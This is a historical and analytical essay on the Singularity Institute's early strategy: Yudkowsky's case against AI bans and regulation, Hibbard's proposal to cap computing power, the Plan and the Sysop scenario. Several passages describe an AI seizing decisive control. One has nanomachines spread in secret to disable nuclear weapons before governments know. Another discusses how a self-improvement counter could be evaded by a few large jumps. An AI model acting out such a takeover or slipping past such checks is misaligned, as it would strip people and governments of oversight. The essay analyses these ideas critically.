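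Even a campaign that never changed a law could do damage. He expected it to spread the idea that AI was evil and to make the public lump the institute in with everyone else in the field. It would also encourage people to see AIs as a rival tribe that humans had to keep down, which he considered a serious misunderstanding of how such minds would work. He doubted that the campaigners would notice any of this, because people who believe they can stop AI don't usually plan for failure.

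He attributed the appeal of relinquishment to psychology. When people hear of a threat, he wrote, they want to run in the opposite direction, even if a small change of course would be safer, and they want to feel that they are doing something. This may be true of some campaigners, but their motives have no bearing on whether a ban would work. Support for building a superintelligence could equally be explained by saying that it appeals to people who like building things.

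Yudkowsky did allow for a better kind of campaign. Its members would understand the subject, avoid treating AIs as villains and criticise careless projects a little more than careful ones. It would still slow down Friendly AI, but it would not cripple the theory. He thought that hoping for a group with so much scientific knowledge and emotional maturity "verges on fantasy". (The institute later tried to become one.)

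The damage from a failed ban depends on how it fails. If a ban cuts the number of serious projects from fifty to two, and the two are reckless, Yudkowsky is right to be worried. If it delays everyone by ten years and then collapses, researchers gain ten years to work on safety, provided the ban allows that work. Yudkowsky assumed that a ban on building AI would also end safety research. A well-drafted law could ban one and allow the other, but only to the extent that the two kinds of work can be separated.

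### Why he distrusted regulators

Most of these objections do not apply to regulation, because governments could let companies build AI but require them to make it safe. Yudkowsky objected that lawmakers would require the wrong things.

He had heard many proposals for compulsory safety features, and wrote that all of them involved something "unbreakable" or "absolute", like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He thought such features would fail in an AI that could rewrite itself, because no restraint would hold it for long if it stopped wanting to be Friendly. An AI that did want to be Friendly needed freedom to correct its programmers' mistakes, and a regulator would probably see that freedom as a loophole.

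Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could write a good rule even if they had a good theory. The Foresight Institute had published guidelines for nanotechnology, including one that a self-replicating device should encrypt its own blueprint, so that any copying error would turn the blueprint into nonsense. An inspector can check for that fairly easily. But Yudkowsky's theory of Friendliness required, among other things, that the programmers not fool themselves about their own motives when they taught the AI. He compared enforcing this to passing a law that required good programming style. A programmer who did not understand the idea would produce code that looked right but probably wasn't.

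He was no keener on a review board of distinguished scientists. He thought the board could do some good if it knew more than the worst of the leading projects, even if it knew no more than the average researcher. But it would also impose its ideas on all the other projects, and the benefit of correcting the worst one had to outweigh the trouble caused to the rest.

He preferred to rely on "the selection process whereby the smartest researchers have the most advanced projects". He thought researchers clever enough to lead the field would probably be clever enough to deal with Friendliness.

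That expects a lot from cleverness, which on his own model stops being enough once computing power becomes plentiful. After that, the leading project may be the one with the most money. If oversight is ever useful, it will be then, and governments need time to set up a competent agency.

His argument about the difficulty of checking an AI's values was stronger. Regulators can count the chips in a building, but nobody has a reliable way to inspect an advanced AI and find out what it will want after it has become much more intelligent. A law requiring good values therefore needs a test that does not exist, while a law that limits a project's size or bans it altogether does not need such a test.

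### Selective support

Yudkowsky's alternative was selective support, which meant helping the technology that should arrive first instead of trying to hold back the others. He said this was almost always the best way to influence how fast technologies develop relative to one another.

The main advantage of selective support is that it doesn't require political power. A campaign for a ban may achieve nothing until it has won over a legislature, and very little until it has won over several. With selective support, the first supporter does some good, and each new one adds to it. The institute applied the idea by starting its own Friendly AI project, trying to persuade other projects to adopt Friendliness, and spreading the theory as widely as it could.

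Persuasion and theory do add up in this way. If one more project in ten takes safety seriously, the world is a bit safer. The institute's own project doesn't add up like this, because on the founders' third premise the first superhuman AI settles the future, and a project gains nothing from coming a close second. Building therefore also has a threshold, though not a political one.

Selective support also works best when you can fund a useful technology without funding a dangerous one, as with vaccines and viruses. But much of what a team learns about building a Friendly AI will help anyone who wants to build an unfriendly one, and nobody can guarantee that only careful people will read it.

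### Twenty per cent or ninety

Yudkowsky used a numerical example to show how people go wrong when they treat every threat of extinction as equally unacceptable. Rather than definitely taking a 20% risk, they may prefer a 95% chance of taking a 90% risk and a supposed 5% chance of taking none, because this offers some hope of avoiding all danger.

The arithmetic is on his side. The first option carries a total risk of

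0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

or 85.5%, which is more than four times as high as 20%. He also warned that wishful thinking can make a hopeless plan look like a real chance, so even the 5% may be generous.

The figures were only an illustration, but they fit the choice between banning AI and building it carefully. Let s be the chance that the attempt to avoid AI succeeds, f the risk to humanity if it fails, and b the risk of building AI carefully. Avoidance is safer if

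(1 − s) × f < b

which is the same as s > 1 − b/f. With Yudkowsky's figures, f is 90% and b is 20%, so a ban has to succeed more than about 78% of the time. Few people would be that confident about any treaty.

The answer changes quickly as careful building becomes more dangerous. These are the results if f stays at 90%:

| Risk of building AI carefully | Chance of success a ban needs |
|---|---|
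| 20% | more than 78% |
| 45% | more than 50% |
| 60% | more than 33% |
| 80% | more than 11% |
| 90% | any chance at all |

In the last row, even the 5% chance that Yudkowsky mocked is worth taking, because it lowers the risk from 90% to 85.5%. So the example counts against bans only if you know how to build AI fairly safely, and the founders had not yet shown that they knew how.

The 20% also assumes that the careful builders finish first. Suppose they have a chance p of doing so, and that otherwise somebody careless builds the AI and the risk is 90%. The total risk of choosing to build is then

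0.20p + 0.90(1 − p) = 0.90 − 0.70p

If p is 10%, which seems generous for a new charity with a handful of staff, the risk is 83%. A ban would be the better choice if it had more than about an 8% chance of success. At Yudkowsky's 5%, a ban would still be the worse choice, but by 2.5 percentage points instead of 65.

### Hibbard's regulation

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought the institute had misjudged who would build AI. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on computers costing five billion dollars, not on the five-thousand-dollar machines on researchers' desks. The corporations and governments that owned those computers would choose the AIs' goals, whatever the researchers wanted. Corporations would want profit, and governments political and military power. Hibbard believed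 that only a strong public movement, acting through elected governments, could make them serve everyone else.

Yudkowsky replied within a day. He thought Hibbard was worrying about the wrong people. Few people want to destroy the world on purpose, he argued, so the main danger is that somebody will do it by accident. He wrote that "there is nothing to fight over" in deciding whose values an AI should have, because anyone who knew how to give an AI values could choose ones that were fair to the whole species. Anyone who didn't know how would get something other than what they had asked for.

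He also listed six assumptions that he attributed to Hibbard and rejected. They can be paraphrased as follows:

- AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals.
- An AI's power depends on how much computing goes into it, and everyone has much the same kind of AI.
- AI improves gradually everywhere, without a hard takeoff or a decisive first AI.
- Giving an AI whatever morality you like is easy.
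- Government employees can look at a design and see whether it is safe.
- The choices involved are ones that voters can understand and have good reason to argue about.

More than twenty years later, Hibbard looks right about how much money advanced AI would take. The companies with the most advanced AIs train them in data centres that cost billions of dollars. Computing power has mattered enormously, several companies have stayed close to one another in capability, and there has been no hard takeoff so far. But Yudkowsky was right that it is hard to give an AI dependable values, and that officials cannot tell what those values are by inspecting a design. The outcome is awkward for both men, because large organisations are in control, as Hibbard expected, but don't fully understand what they are making, as Yudkowsky expected.

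On 26 May 2003, Yudkowsky challenged supporters of AI regulation on the mailing lists: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to improve the chances of a safe Singularity if a government tried to enforce it. He said that no supporter of regulation had yet met this challenge.

Hibbard answered three days later. His rule covered any machine that could learn and could perform at least N mathematical operations per second. Such a machine's only initial goal would have to be human happiness, and experts in human behaviour would train it to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. Hibbard guessed that N should be about 10¹⁵, high enough to allow ordinary uses such as weather forecasting.

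He described a strict system and a looser one for enforcing the limit. Under the strict system, only a government project, like the one that built the atomic bomb, could develop learning machines above the limit. The looser system would also license private projects, but inspectors would work inside their design teams, and the designers would have to prove they had complied.

His main idea for catching cheats was to monitor the hardware, because "computing chips are widely available, but chip factories aren't". Manufacturers could build powerful chips that detected when too many were joined together and stopped working unless the owner had a certificate. Governments could restrict the most powerful chips to inspected sites. Police could recruit informers, since it is hard to do something as ambitious as creating AI without many people knowing. Treaties would set up an international body like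 the one that inspects nuclear sites.

Hibbard admitted that surprises could wreck the plan. For example, Saddam Hussein could buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire brilliant designers to create an unsafe singularity in a remote part of Kazakhstan.

His rule about happiness is what Yudkowsky had predicted regulators would produce. It sounds kind and would fit into a statute, but a powerful AI might satisfy it by manufacturing smiling faces with no happy people behind them. Making the rule compulsory would have prevented anyone from using a better design.

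The rules about chips don't require a theory of Friendliness, because an inspector only has to find out how much computing power somebody has. Hibbard could have met most of Yudkowsky's challenge by keeping only the second half of his answer. Two decades later, MIRI came to support limits on computing power in its own treaty proposals.

Hibbard's limits would have needed constant revision. He thought 10¹² operations per second would be plenty for a chip in an ordinary home, but a PlayStation 5, released in 2020, performs about ten times that many. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, reaches roughly 10¹⁵, his limit for an entire machine, in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. The largest AI projects use tens of thousands of such chips or more, so a modern limit could be far above anything found in a home. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a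 given ability, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit.

Hibbard pressed the institute about enforcement again in *Open Source AI*. He pointed out that it wanted strict constraints on AI design and asked how anyone could enforce them except through government. He wondered whether the institute meant to create an AI that would take control of the world before governments had time to react. The founders' argument implied that the answer was more or less yes, although they expected the AI to be benevolent and did not think of it as working for them.

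His own position had also shifted. He now wanted AI designs to be public, so that many people could look for errors and the powerful could not keep the benefits to themselves. He accepted that this might help malicious or incompetent people. His solution, which was very close to selective support, was for good people to build AI faster than bad people, and for the good AIs to stop the bad ones.

### Everyone, a majority or a few

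Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a chapter he wrote in 2006, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He now sorted plans for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate:

- A unanimous strategy needs everybody, so one person or small group can ruin it.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most of some large body, such as a legislature, a country's voters or the members of the United Nations.
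- A local strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place.

He considered strategies that need everyone's cooperation unworkable, though people kept proposing them. Strategies that need only a majority sometimes succeed, but they can take decades, and he advised against starting one without being prepared to devote a lifetime to it. He thought it far easier to raise a hundred million dollars than to bring about a worldwide political change.

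On this scheme, speeding up a good technology is a local strategy, slowing down a dangerous one is majoritarian, and stopping it completely usually has to be unanimous. So he now described slowing AI as difficult, whereas in 2001 he had mainly argued about stopping it. He recommended asking how much people could really speed technologies up or slow them down, and which order of arrival to aim for within those limits.

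He added that majoritarian strategies work only if a lone defector cannot cause a global catastrophe. Whether an AI can do that is a fact about the world that people cannot change by voting. If the first sufficiently powerful AI could wipe out humanity, getting most AIs right is not enough.

The condition is correct, but it concerns what a defector's AI could do, and a ban also depends on who is able to defect. If anyone with a laptop can build a superintelligence, a ban needs the cooperation of billions of people. If building one takes chips that only a few factories can make, a ban needs the cooperation of the governments that control those factories, plus enough policing to stop smuggling. Everyone who could build the AI has to refrain in both cases, but getting a few governments to agree is a different sort of problem from getting everyone on Earth to agree.

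Yudkowsky knew that the number of potential defectors could grow. He joked about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", in which the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. If so, a ban would have to get stricter every year or eventually fail, though it could still last long enough to be worthwhile.

By 2010 the institute stated its objection more mildly. Yudkowsky and colleagues mentioned Joy's proposal and replied that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive global treaty "difficult to enforce". They gave this as a reason to concentrate on Friendly AI, but they also wanted research on international cooperation and on how to avoid an arms race that the least careful competitor might win.

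The same document stated that AI was probably a software problem that needed new insight, not a hardware problem that faster chips would solve. If that had been right, a ban would have been hard to enforce, because inspectors can't detect an insight. Joy had made a similar point when he wrote that ideas, unlike uranium, don't have to be mined and can be freely copied. But recent progress in AI has taken both new ideas and a huge amount of hardware, which governments can find.

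### Technologies that people held back

The founders seldom looked closely at what had happened to other technologies. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, examined that history much later. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that people worried about extinction had spent years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence while treating the idea of slowing anyone down as absurdly ambitious. She wanted people to judge both plans by the same standard, though she did not insist that slowing AI was right.

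She listed valuable technologies that safety or ethical worries had apparently held back, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists organised their own moratorium on some early experiments with recombinant DNA and then agreed on guidelines. Several of these restraints spread across very different countries without a treaty.

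Grace also doubted that economic incentives are as overpowering as people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

These examples are good evidence that people don't always build whatever is useful as fast as they can, but weaker evidence that people can stop something altogether. For most of these technologies, a ban only has to keep them rare, in Yudkowsky's sense. A researcher in China used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos that became babies, and went to prison for it. Restraint has kept such experiments rare, but it did not prevent them entirely. A ban on superintelligence would have to prevent even the first one if that one is decisive, because sending its creator to prison afterwards would not help.

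Even a temporary delay is still worth something. Grace noticed a habit of treating such a delay as no delay at all, and any rule that misses one project as worthless. Yudkowsky showed some of this habit in his 2001 argument. He weighed a few years' delay only against the risk of letting a rogue state or group build AI first, and did not ask what people might do with the time.

Grace disliked loose talk of "we" as much as Yudkowsky had, but drew nearly the opposite lesson. He concluded that nobody could decide, because there was no united "we". She pointed out that many groups could act, and that people often give up because their own group has no good options. For example, if only fear of China keeps the United States from restraining itself, then China is in a good position to propose that both slow down.

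She also used a simple game to question whether AI is an arms race. Two players each decide whether to build, which costs one unit. If only one of them builds, it takes ten units from the other. But if anybody builds, there is a chance that everything is destroyed and both players lose ten. When that chance is 50%, these are the average results for one player:

| | The other builds | The other holds back |
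|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

You do best by copying the other player. If both expect restraint, neither has a reason to break it.

More generally, let d be the chance of destruction. Building alone is worth 9 − 20d, so it beats holding back only if d is below 45%. If the other player is building, joining in is worth −1 − 10d and staying out is worth −10, so joining is better only if d is below 90%. Below 45% there is a true arms race, and at 90% or above nobody gains by building.

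Grace acknowledged making up the payoffs, so the percentages should not be applied to real countries. But they suggest that Yudkowsky's two risks would affect a ban differently. If everyone believes that AI carries a 20% risk, rivals will race, and a ban will be very hard to keep. If everyone believes that the risk is 90%, a ban needs almost no enforcement. Bans are therefore most practical when they are most needed, provided that the players agree about the danger, but in practice the builders tend to be the people who think the danger is lowest.

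### Chips, withdrawals and downloads

The supply of advanced chips is much more concentrated than the founders' picture of a hacker in a basement suggests. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. Hibbard's remark about factories has become truer since 2003. Anyone trying to build a leading AI in secret would have to get tens of thousands of chips from a few suppliers and find an enormous amount of electricity to run them.

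Governments have also shown that they can act quickly against a single developer. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, a leading AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of a model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) described the result as licensing in practice, even though an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

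The government did not need Congress to agree on a theory of Friendliness to impose the restriction, and the company complied. That counts against the idea that the state can't restrain leading developers. But the restriction lasted 19 days and applied to existing models made by an American company under American law. Yudkowsky had always accepted that governments could restrict how people used a technology, but he denied that they could stop everyone everywhere from inventing it, and the withdrawal did not test that claim.

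The best evidence for his view comes from models that anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, no government can take back all the copies. And if only American companies had to stop, a competitor outside American jurisdiction could catch up with them within a few months.

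If the leading country stopped developing AI, its rivals might not overtake it as quickly as a three-month gap suggests, because followers learn from the leader's methods and products and may slow down when there is nobody to follow. Joy made this argument about biological weapons, saying that whoever does the hard work first makes it easy for everybody else. The three-month gap is a reason to doubt both that one country could stop AI by itself and that one country gains much safety by staying ahead.

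Moonshot is also a large company that one government could shut down, not a lone hacker. Downloading has put powerful AI into private hands sooner than better home computers would have, but the people who download a model still can't train its successor. In Yudkowsky's sequence of states, factions, lone programmers and accidents, the ability to build the most advanced AI has so far spread only as far as big companies in a few countries. Anyone with the necessary hardware can run a model three months older.

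## The plan to be first

If nobody could stop superhuman AI, the founders could still try to build it before anyone else did. Their first plan relied on an industry to do most of the work, and their second relied on a small private team.

### An industry built on free software

Yudkowsky worked out the *Plan* backwards from its goal. In 1998 he had published a design for a seed AI, but he could not say how anyone would get the programmers, tools and computers to build it. Before dawn on 28 April 1999, he thought of a series of steps that led from a new programming language to a seed AI, and decided to write the *Plan*.

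He expected a project working alone to spend all its money writing and debugging a few simple algorithms. The World Wide Web had grown much faster, because a few people designed the basic technology and everybody else supplied the pages. He wanted AI to grow the same way, with the institute giving away the core of an AI and volunteers and companies doing most of the remaining work.

Companies needed a reason to join in. AI businesses had repeatedly promised to replace human experts and failed, so Yudkowsky proposed instead to use AI to make software cheaper to write. He compared a programmer to a blind painter, because people have a part of the brain for seeing but none for reading code. By his figures, computing took half of all capital spending in the United States, so even a modest saving would be worth a lot. An AI that helped programmers would also have to understand programs, as a self-improving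 AI must.

He expected the work to go roughly like this:

1. Volunteers write Flare, a new programming language. It stores programs and data as XML, a format that lets people attach notes to any part without breaking the rest.
2. The institute starts Aicore, an open-source AI core. Other programmers add a module for each subject they want it to handle. For cash-flow analysis, somebody writes a module that represents the money and notices simple facts about it, and Aicore supplies general skills such as planning and prediction.
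3. Companies use Aicore to write and debug software, and improve it for their own profit. Copies of the AI swap useful tricks through a "Planetary AI Pool".
4. The AIs learn to translate any programming language into Flare, and Flare into fast machine code. This is the self-optimising compiler, an idea of Clemmensen's. An AI can now read and speed up all of its own code.
5. A central project turns the best version of Aicore into a seed AI, which Yudkowsky called Elisson.

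The hardest part comes after the compiler. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to rewrite its own code would become a finely tuned program with no important new ideas. To go further, it needed what he called a "spark of creativity". He proposed to explain to it every part of Elisson's design and the reasons for it, and thought that an AI that fully understood itself would be a short step from inventing a better one. That step may not be short, since many mechanics understand an engine completely and never invent a better one.

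Yudkowsky's main precedent for the plan was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that worked out rules of thumb and applied them to subjects as different as games and chip design. He considered it the only serious attempt anyone had made at a whole artificial mind, and was encouraged that it had gone fairly well. But he noted that Eurisko's source code was not available, so programmers could not examine or extend it.

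The rest existed mostly in his notes. He had half a megabyte of them on Flare but no finished design, and he admitted to "aggravated vaporware", meaning that he had advertised software that didn't exist. He wrote that the first version of Aicore was simply an idea. He hoped it would do something impressive within two or three years of the start and have a substantial number of users after four. That left six years to reach a seed AI by his 2010 deadline.

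### What the money was for

The start-up budget of about $100,000, with $300,000 available to last three years, would pay for two full-time programmers. One would work on Flare, and Yudkowsky would work on Aicore. He did not think that two programmers were likely to bring about the Singularity. They were supposed to produce something that would attract more money, and he sketched what the institute could do at each level:

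| Money available | What the institute could do |
|---|---|
| $1,000 to $12,000 | Get charity status and apply for grants |
| $100,000 to $1 million | Run one or two projects |
| About $10 million | Pay development teams, writers and a full-time evangelist |
| $100 million to $1 billion or more | Pay for seed AI research at full speed, with a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement |

Yudkowsky warned that these figures might be wrong by a factor of ten or more, because he could find very little about what charities cost to run, though he knew that the Foresight Institute had spent $404,000 in 1997. He hoped to find a donor rich enough that he could stop worrying about the Singularity Institute's funding, and he hoped the institute would eventually become the favourite charity of Silicon Valley's millionaires.

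He decided against starting a company. Investors would probably insist on owning the code, leaving the project with ten paid programmers instead of one paid programmer and a thousand volunteers. They might also object that his actual aim was to end the human condition, with any profits as "a pleasant side-effect".

He also feared that when the seed AI was ready to run, his own board of directors would lose their nerve or demand unworkable rules like Asimov's laws. His answer to who should decide how to program it was "Well, me, of course", or more generally, whoever knew most about the AI. He added that this might not be him, and that he hoped to find a replacement. He did not want to put the matter to a vote of Singularitarians, or even of the whole planet, because he thought it was an engineering question and that politics would make the answer worse.

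The plan relied partly on open-source code to protect the engineers from the board. If the directors interfered, the engineers could take the code and start another institute. But this did not protect anyone else from an engineer who was wrong.

### From an industry to one team

The institute dropped most of this within months of opening. According to the note Yudkowsky added to the *Plan*, an AI industry might no longer be necessary, and the institute did not currently intend to develop its AI as open source. Three stages of a seed AI, designed by a private research team, had replaced the long series of technologies. The main reason was the new theory of seed AI he had announced in May, which seemed to need fewer resources. If the problem turned out to be harder than expected, he wrote, the old plan could serve as a fallback.

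This made the project affordable for a charity, but it also removed most of the ways to discover a mistake. Under the old plan, customers would have used each version of Aicore for ordinary work and stopped using it if it was no good. A private team working from a theory could be wrong for years before it had a program to test. The theory was also the only new evidence that the task had become cheaper.

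The change also suited the institute's growing concern with benevolence, although Yudkowsky did not give that as the reason. In January he had mainly wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology, so it mattered less whose AI came first. Once he thought that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, other AI projects became rivals too, and a free, powerful AI core would have helped careless projects as much as careful ones.

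In July 2001 a mailing list subscriber asked why the institute had no open-source AI project, given how many programmers would have liked to help. Yudkowsky replied that the institute might try opening up the development of tools, which was a much smaller invitation than the one in the *Plan*.

### Why the first AI would settle everything

Coming first is decisive only if the winner can get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky thought a seed AI would do so because of the hard takeoff. Human intelligence evolved without a loop of self-improvement, so he saw no reason for an AI's progress to level off at the human level. He added that Cro-Magnons were better computer programmers than Neanderthals, and concluded that a small increase in intelligence near the human level might make a big difference.

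A simple sum shows what this argument needs. Suppose that the first redesign adds 10 points to an AI's intelligence, and that each later redesign adds r times as much as the one before. The total gain is

10 + 10r + 10r² + …

If r is less than 1, the total gain is 10/(1 − r). With r at 0.5, the AI gains 20 points and then more or less stops. With r at 1.1, every gain is larger than the last and the total has no limit. Yudkowsky had a good reason to doubt that progress would stop exactly at human level. But he had no measurement of r, and his argument also depended on each redesign being quick. If every round required a year of experiments or a new computer, rivals would have time to catch up.

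Under the *Plan*, if the institute's own computers were too slow, it would quietly spend a couple of million dollars to rent a supercomputer for a few days. The AI would then use the laboratory in the basement to invent molecular nanotechnology, probably in a couple of days. Tiny machines would spread around the world in secret until there were enough to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. Yudkowsky meant this as a rescue, but governments would have learned of it only after the machines had disabled their weapons.

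In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky suggested that any mind able to solve the protein folding problem could have nanotechnology as soon as commercial laboratories had made the DNA and proteins it ordered. That was too optimistic. In 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. Biologists found it extremely useful, but general-purpose molecular machines did not follow. Yudkowsky did not think his argument depended on nanotechnology, since he expected superhuman intelligence to be enormously powerful by itself.

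### The Sysop and the ace of spades

A decisive winner might still choose to share the world with other AIs. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and used *Diaspora* to explain why. In this novel by Greg Egan, most people live as software in many independent communities. Yudkowsky imagined that each new superhuman AI became the operating system of its own community, and that people moved to whichever one they liked. Even if most of these AIs were good, new ones would keep appearing, and sooner or later one would be an aggressor that seized everything outside the others' defences. He compared this to turning over playing cards until you reach the ace of spades.

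If each new AI has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, independently of the others, the chance that the first n AIs include no aggressor is 0.99ⁿ. By the 69th AI, there is a better than even chance that at least one has been an aggressor.

Perfect defences would prevent the conquest, but a cruel AI could then torture trillions of conscious beings inside its own community, and nobody outside could break in to help them.

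Yudkowsky called his answer to both problems the Sysop scenario, after the system operators who look after computer networks. A single benevolent AI would underlie everything in the Solar System, as an operating system does the programs on a computer. People could do as they liked with their own property unless they tried to use it against somebody else. If you tried to turn yours into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, you would get something like an error message. He imagined that everyone then alive could choose to take a six-billionth share of the Solar System, live as software, or stay on Earth as they were.

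Yudkowsky did not expect the details of the Sysop scenario to be right, and thought the picture was too familiar to be a real future. The programmers would not impose a Sysop, and a Friendly AI would create one only if it predicted good results. It would favour many independent civilisations if it found that no single entity should have so much power. Yudkowsky thought people feared concentrated power because humans had evolved to abuse it, and he saw no reason for a designed mind to have the same weakness.

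The argument from the cards assumes that the good AIs do nothing about new arrivals. They could agree to inspect each new AI before it became dangerous, and an aggressor that arrived tenth might face nine older and stronger AIs. So the argument supports having some authority that covers the whole Solar System, but that authority could be an alliance rather than a single AI.

A Sysop also limits the gamble to the first AI without making that AI any safer. If a team's AI has a 50% chance of being an aggressor, turning it into the Sysop gives humanity a 50% chance of disaster at once. Stopping after the first AI is attractive only to people who have good reason to trust it.

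### How a small team could win

A rival could save time by leaving out Friendliness, but not much if Yudkowsky was right that Friendliness needed at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI. If a careless team took five years, a careful team working at the same speed would then take at most five and a half. Yudkowsky thought differences in money and talent would usually matter more than this delay.

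Yudkowsky based the estimate on his own theory of Friendliness, since nobody had built a Friendly AI and measured the work involved. The estimate also covers only implementing a design. He accepted that Friendliness might require great depth of understanding, even compared with the rest of AI, and finding the right design could take far longer than programming it. A 10% handicap could also easily decide a race between equals, though it would matter little against a weak rival.

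The same difficulty affected Yudkowsky's plan for supervising the takeoff. He proposed a counter that would track how many improvements the AI had made since its programmers last checked it. For example, an AI that normally made 1,000 improvements a day would stop improving itself and call the programmers if it reached 50,000 without a check. At 51,000 it would save its work and shut down. Yudkowsky called this a makeshift safeguard, because the AI might take off through a few very large improvements that would barely raise the count. He still thought every self-improving AI should have a counter, because it was fairly easy to program.

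But checking takes time, and other projects could use that time to catch up. He therefore advised keeping the supervised stage short, and even shorter if rivals were close behind. A team with a week's lead would have less time to look for mistakes than a team with a year's lead, even though it had as many to find.

The institute also assumed that the best researchers would lead the field. Yudkowsky had used this assumption to argue against regulation, and here it implied that a tiny charity with enough talent could beat better-funded rivals. In the *Plan*, he quoted the AI pioneer John McCarthy's joke that the field needed 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects. Yudkowsky was not sure how much of this was still needed. He hoped to be the Drexler of superhuman AI, and he hoped that one Drexler and another 0.3 Manhattan Projects would be enough.

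### What the institute produced

The institute's first software project was Flare. Yudkowsky had recommended in the *Plan* that the institute start with Flare because it was the easiest and most conventional part, and would provide experience and credibility before the institute attempted Aicore. Yudkowsky (2001) announced the project's formal launch under a programmer called Dmitriy Myshkin on 24 July 2001 in *Fwd*, a forwarded email. The Flare Project's website listed a team of five, including Yudkowsky, who was responsible for the specifications and architecture.

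The institute had not yet written any code for Flare, its planned programming language. In an overview of the project, the Singularity Institute (2001) said it hoped to write the first line in late August. It wanted Flare to let an AI inspect and alter its own source code without its programmers having to become compiler experts. But it already expected to start work on the AI before Flare was ready, and to make do with Python, at least for the prototype. The institute cancelled Flare in 2003, according to Timelines.

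The institute mainly produced papers in these years. *Creating Friendly AI* appeared in 2001, and in April 2002 Yudkowsky circulated a draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, on how a mind might work. On 30 April 2003, according to Timelines, he told supporters that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book about rationality.

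Nearly three years after its founding, the Singularity Institute was still looking for people to write its AI. *The SIAI Voice* (2004), its bulletin for supporters, listed an "AI Project Update" that May, after items about fundraising and new staff. The institute never produced a seed AI. This doesn't prove that a small team could not have built one, because the institute hardly had a team. But it also failed to finish Flare, which Yudkowsky had chosen as a project that ordinary good programmers could complete.

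### How companies built advanced AI

The companies that did build advanced AI spent far more than any sum in the *Plan*. For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, October 2026). The total is up to $740 billion. Some of it has nothing to do with AI, and much of the rest pays for computers that serve customers.

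A single AI company is a closer comparison. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, The Next Web, November 2026). That implies costs of about $21 billion in three months, or nearly $160,000 a minute. The institute's three-year budget of $300,000 would have covered OpenAI's costs for about two minutes, or about four after adjusting for inflation.

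The top of Yudkowsky's range, a billion dollars, is a fairer figure to use, since he never expected $300,000 to pay for the whole job. It would last OpenAI less than five days. McCarthy's 0.3 Manhattan Projects, very roughly $10 billion in today's money, would last about six weeks. OpenAI's costs include running its models for customers, so they overstate the cost of developing one, but on any plausible estimate development alone would still cost far more than a small charity's budget.

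Yudkowsky's first plan was much closer to what happened than the plan that replaced it. A profitable industry did develop AI, and tools to help programmers became one of its most important products. Anthropic's Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, October 2026).

Yudkowsky wrongly expected people to write an AI's knowledge and skills by hand, one module at a time, and rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. Today's models learn most of what they know from enormous amounts of data, using methods that are simple compared with Aicore. That gave an advantage to whoever could afford the most computing power. Someone may yet discover a design that needs far less, but in more than twenty-five years no small team has used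 one to overtake the large companies.

AI has begun to speed up its own development, as the founders expected. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

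Even at 26%, the effect on speed may be modest. Suppose that Claude finishes its share instantly and the other 74% takes as long as before. The whole job then goes

1/0.74 ≈ 1.35

times as fast. At 90%, the same sum gives ten times. The true figures could be higher, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because experiments have to wait for computers. The large gains come late, when people are doing only a small part of the work, so a modest speed-up now does not rule out a very fast one later. But the loop runs through a large company's staff and data centres, and a small team with an equally clever program would still need the computers.

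In 2001 Yudkowsky considered what would follow if money turned out to matter much more than the researchers' intelligence. Humanity's safety would then depend on how widely AI researchers knew and accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. A charity could help spread such a theory without being the first to build AI, but it would need to have one, and Yudkowsky soon lost confidence in his own.

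## Why the building stopped

In September 2008, Yudkowsky wrote a series of posts about how he had lost confidence. They appeared on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. He called his earlier selves Eliezer1997, Eliezer2001 and so on, and criticized all of them harshly.

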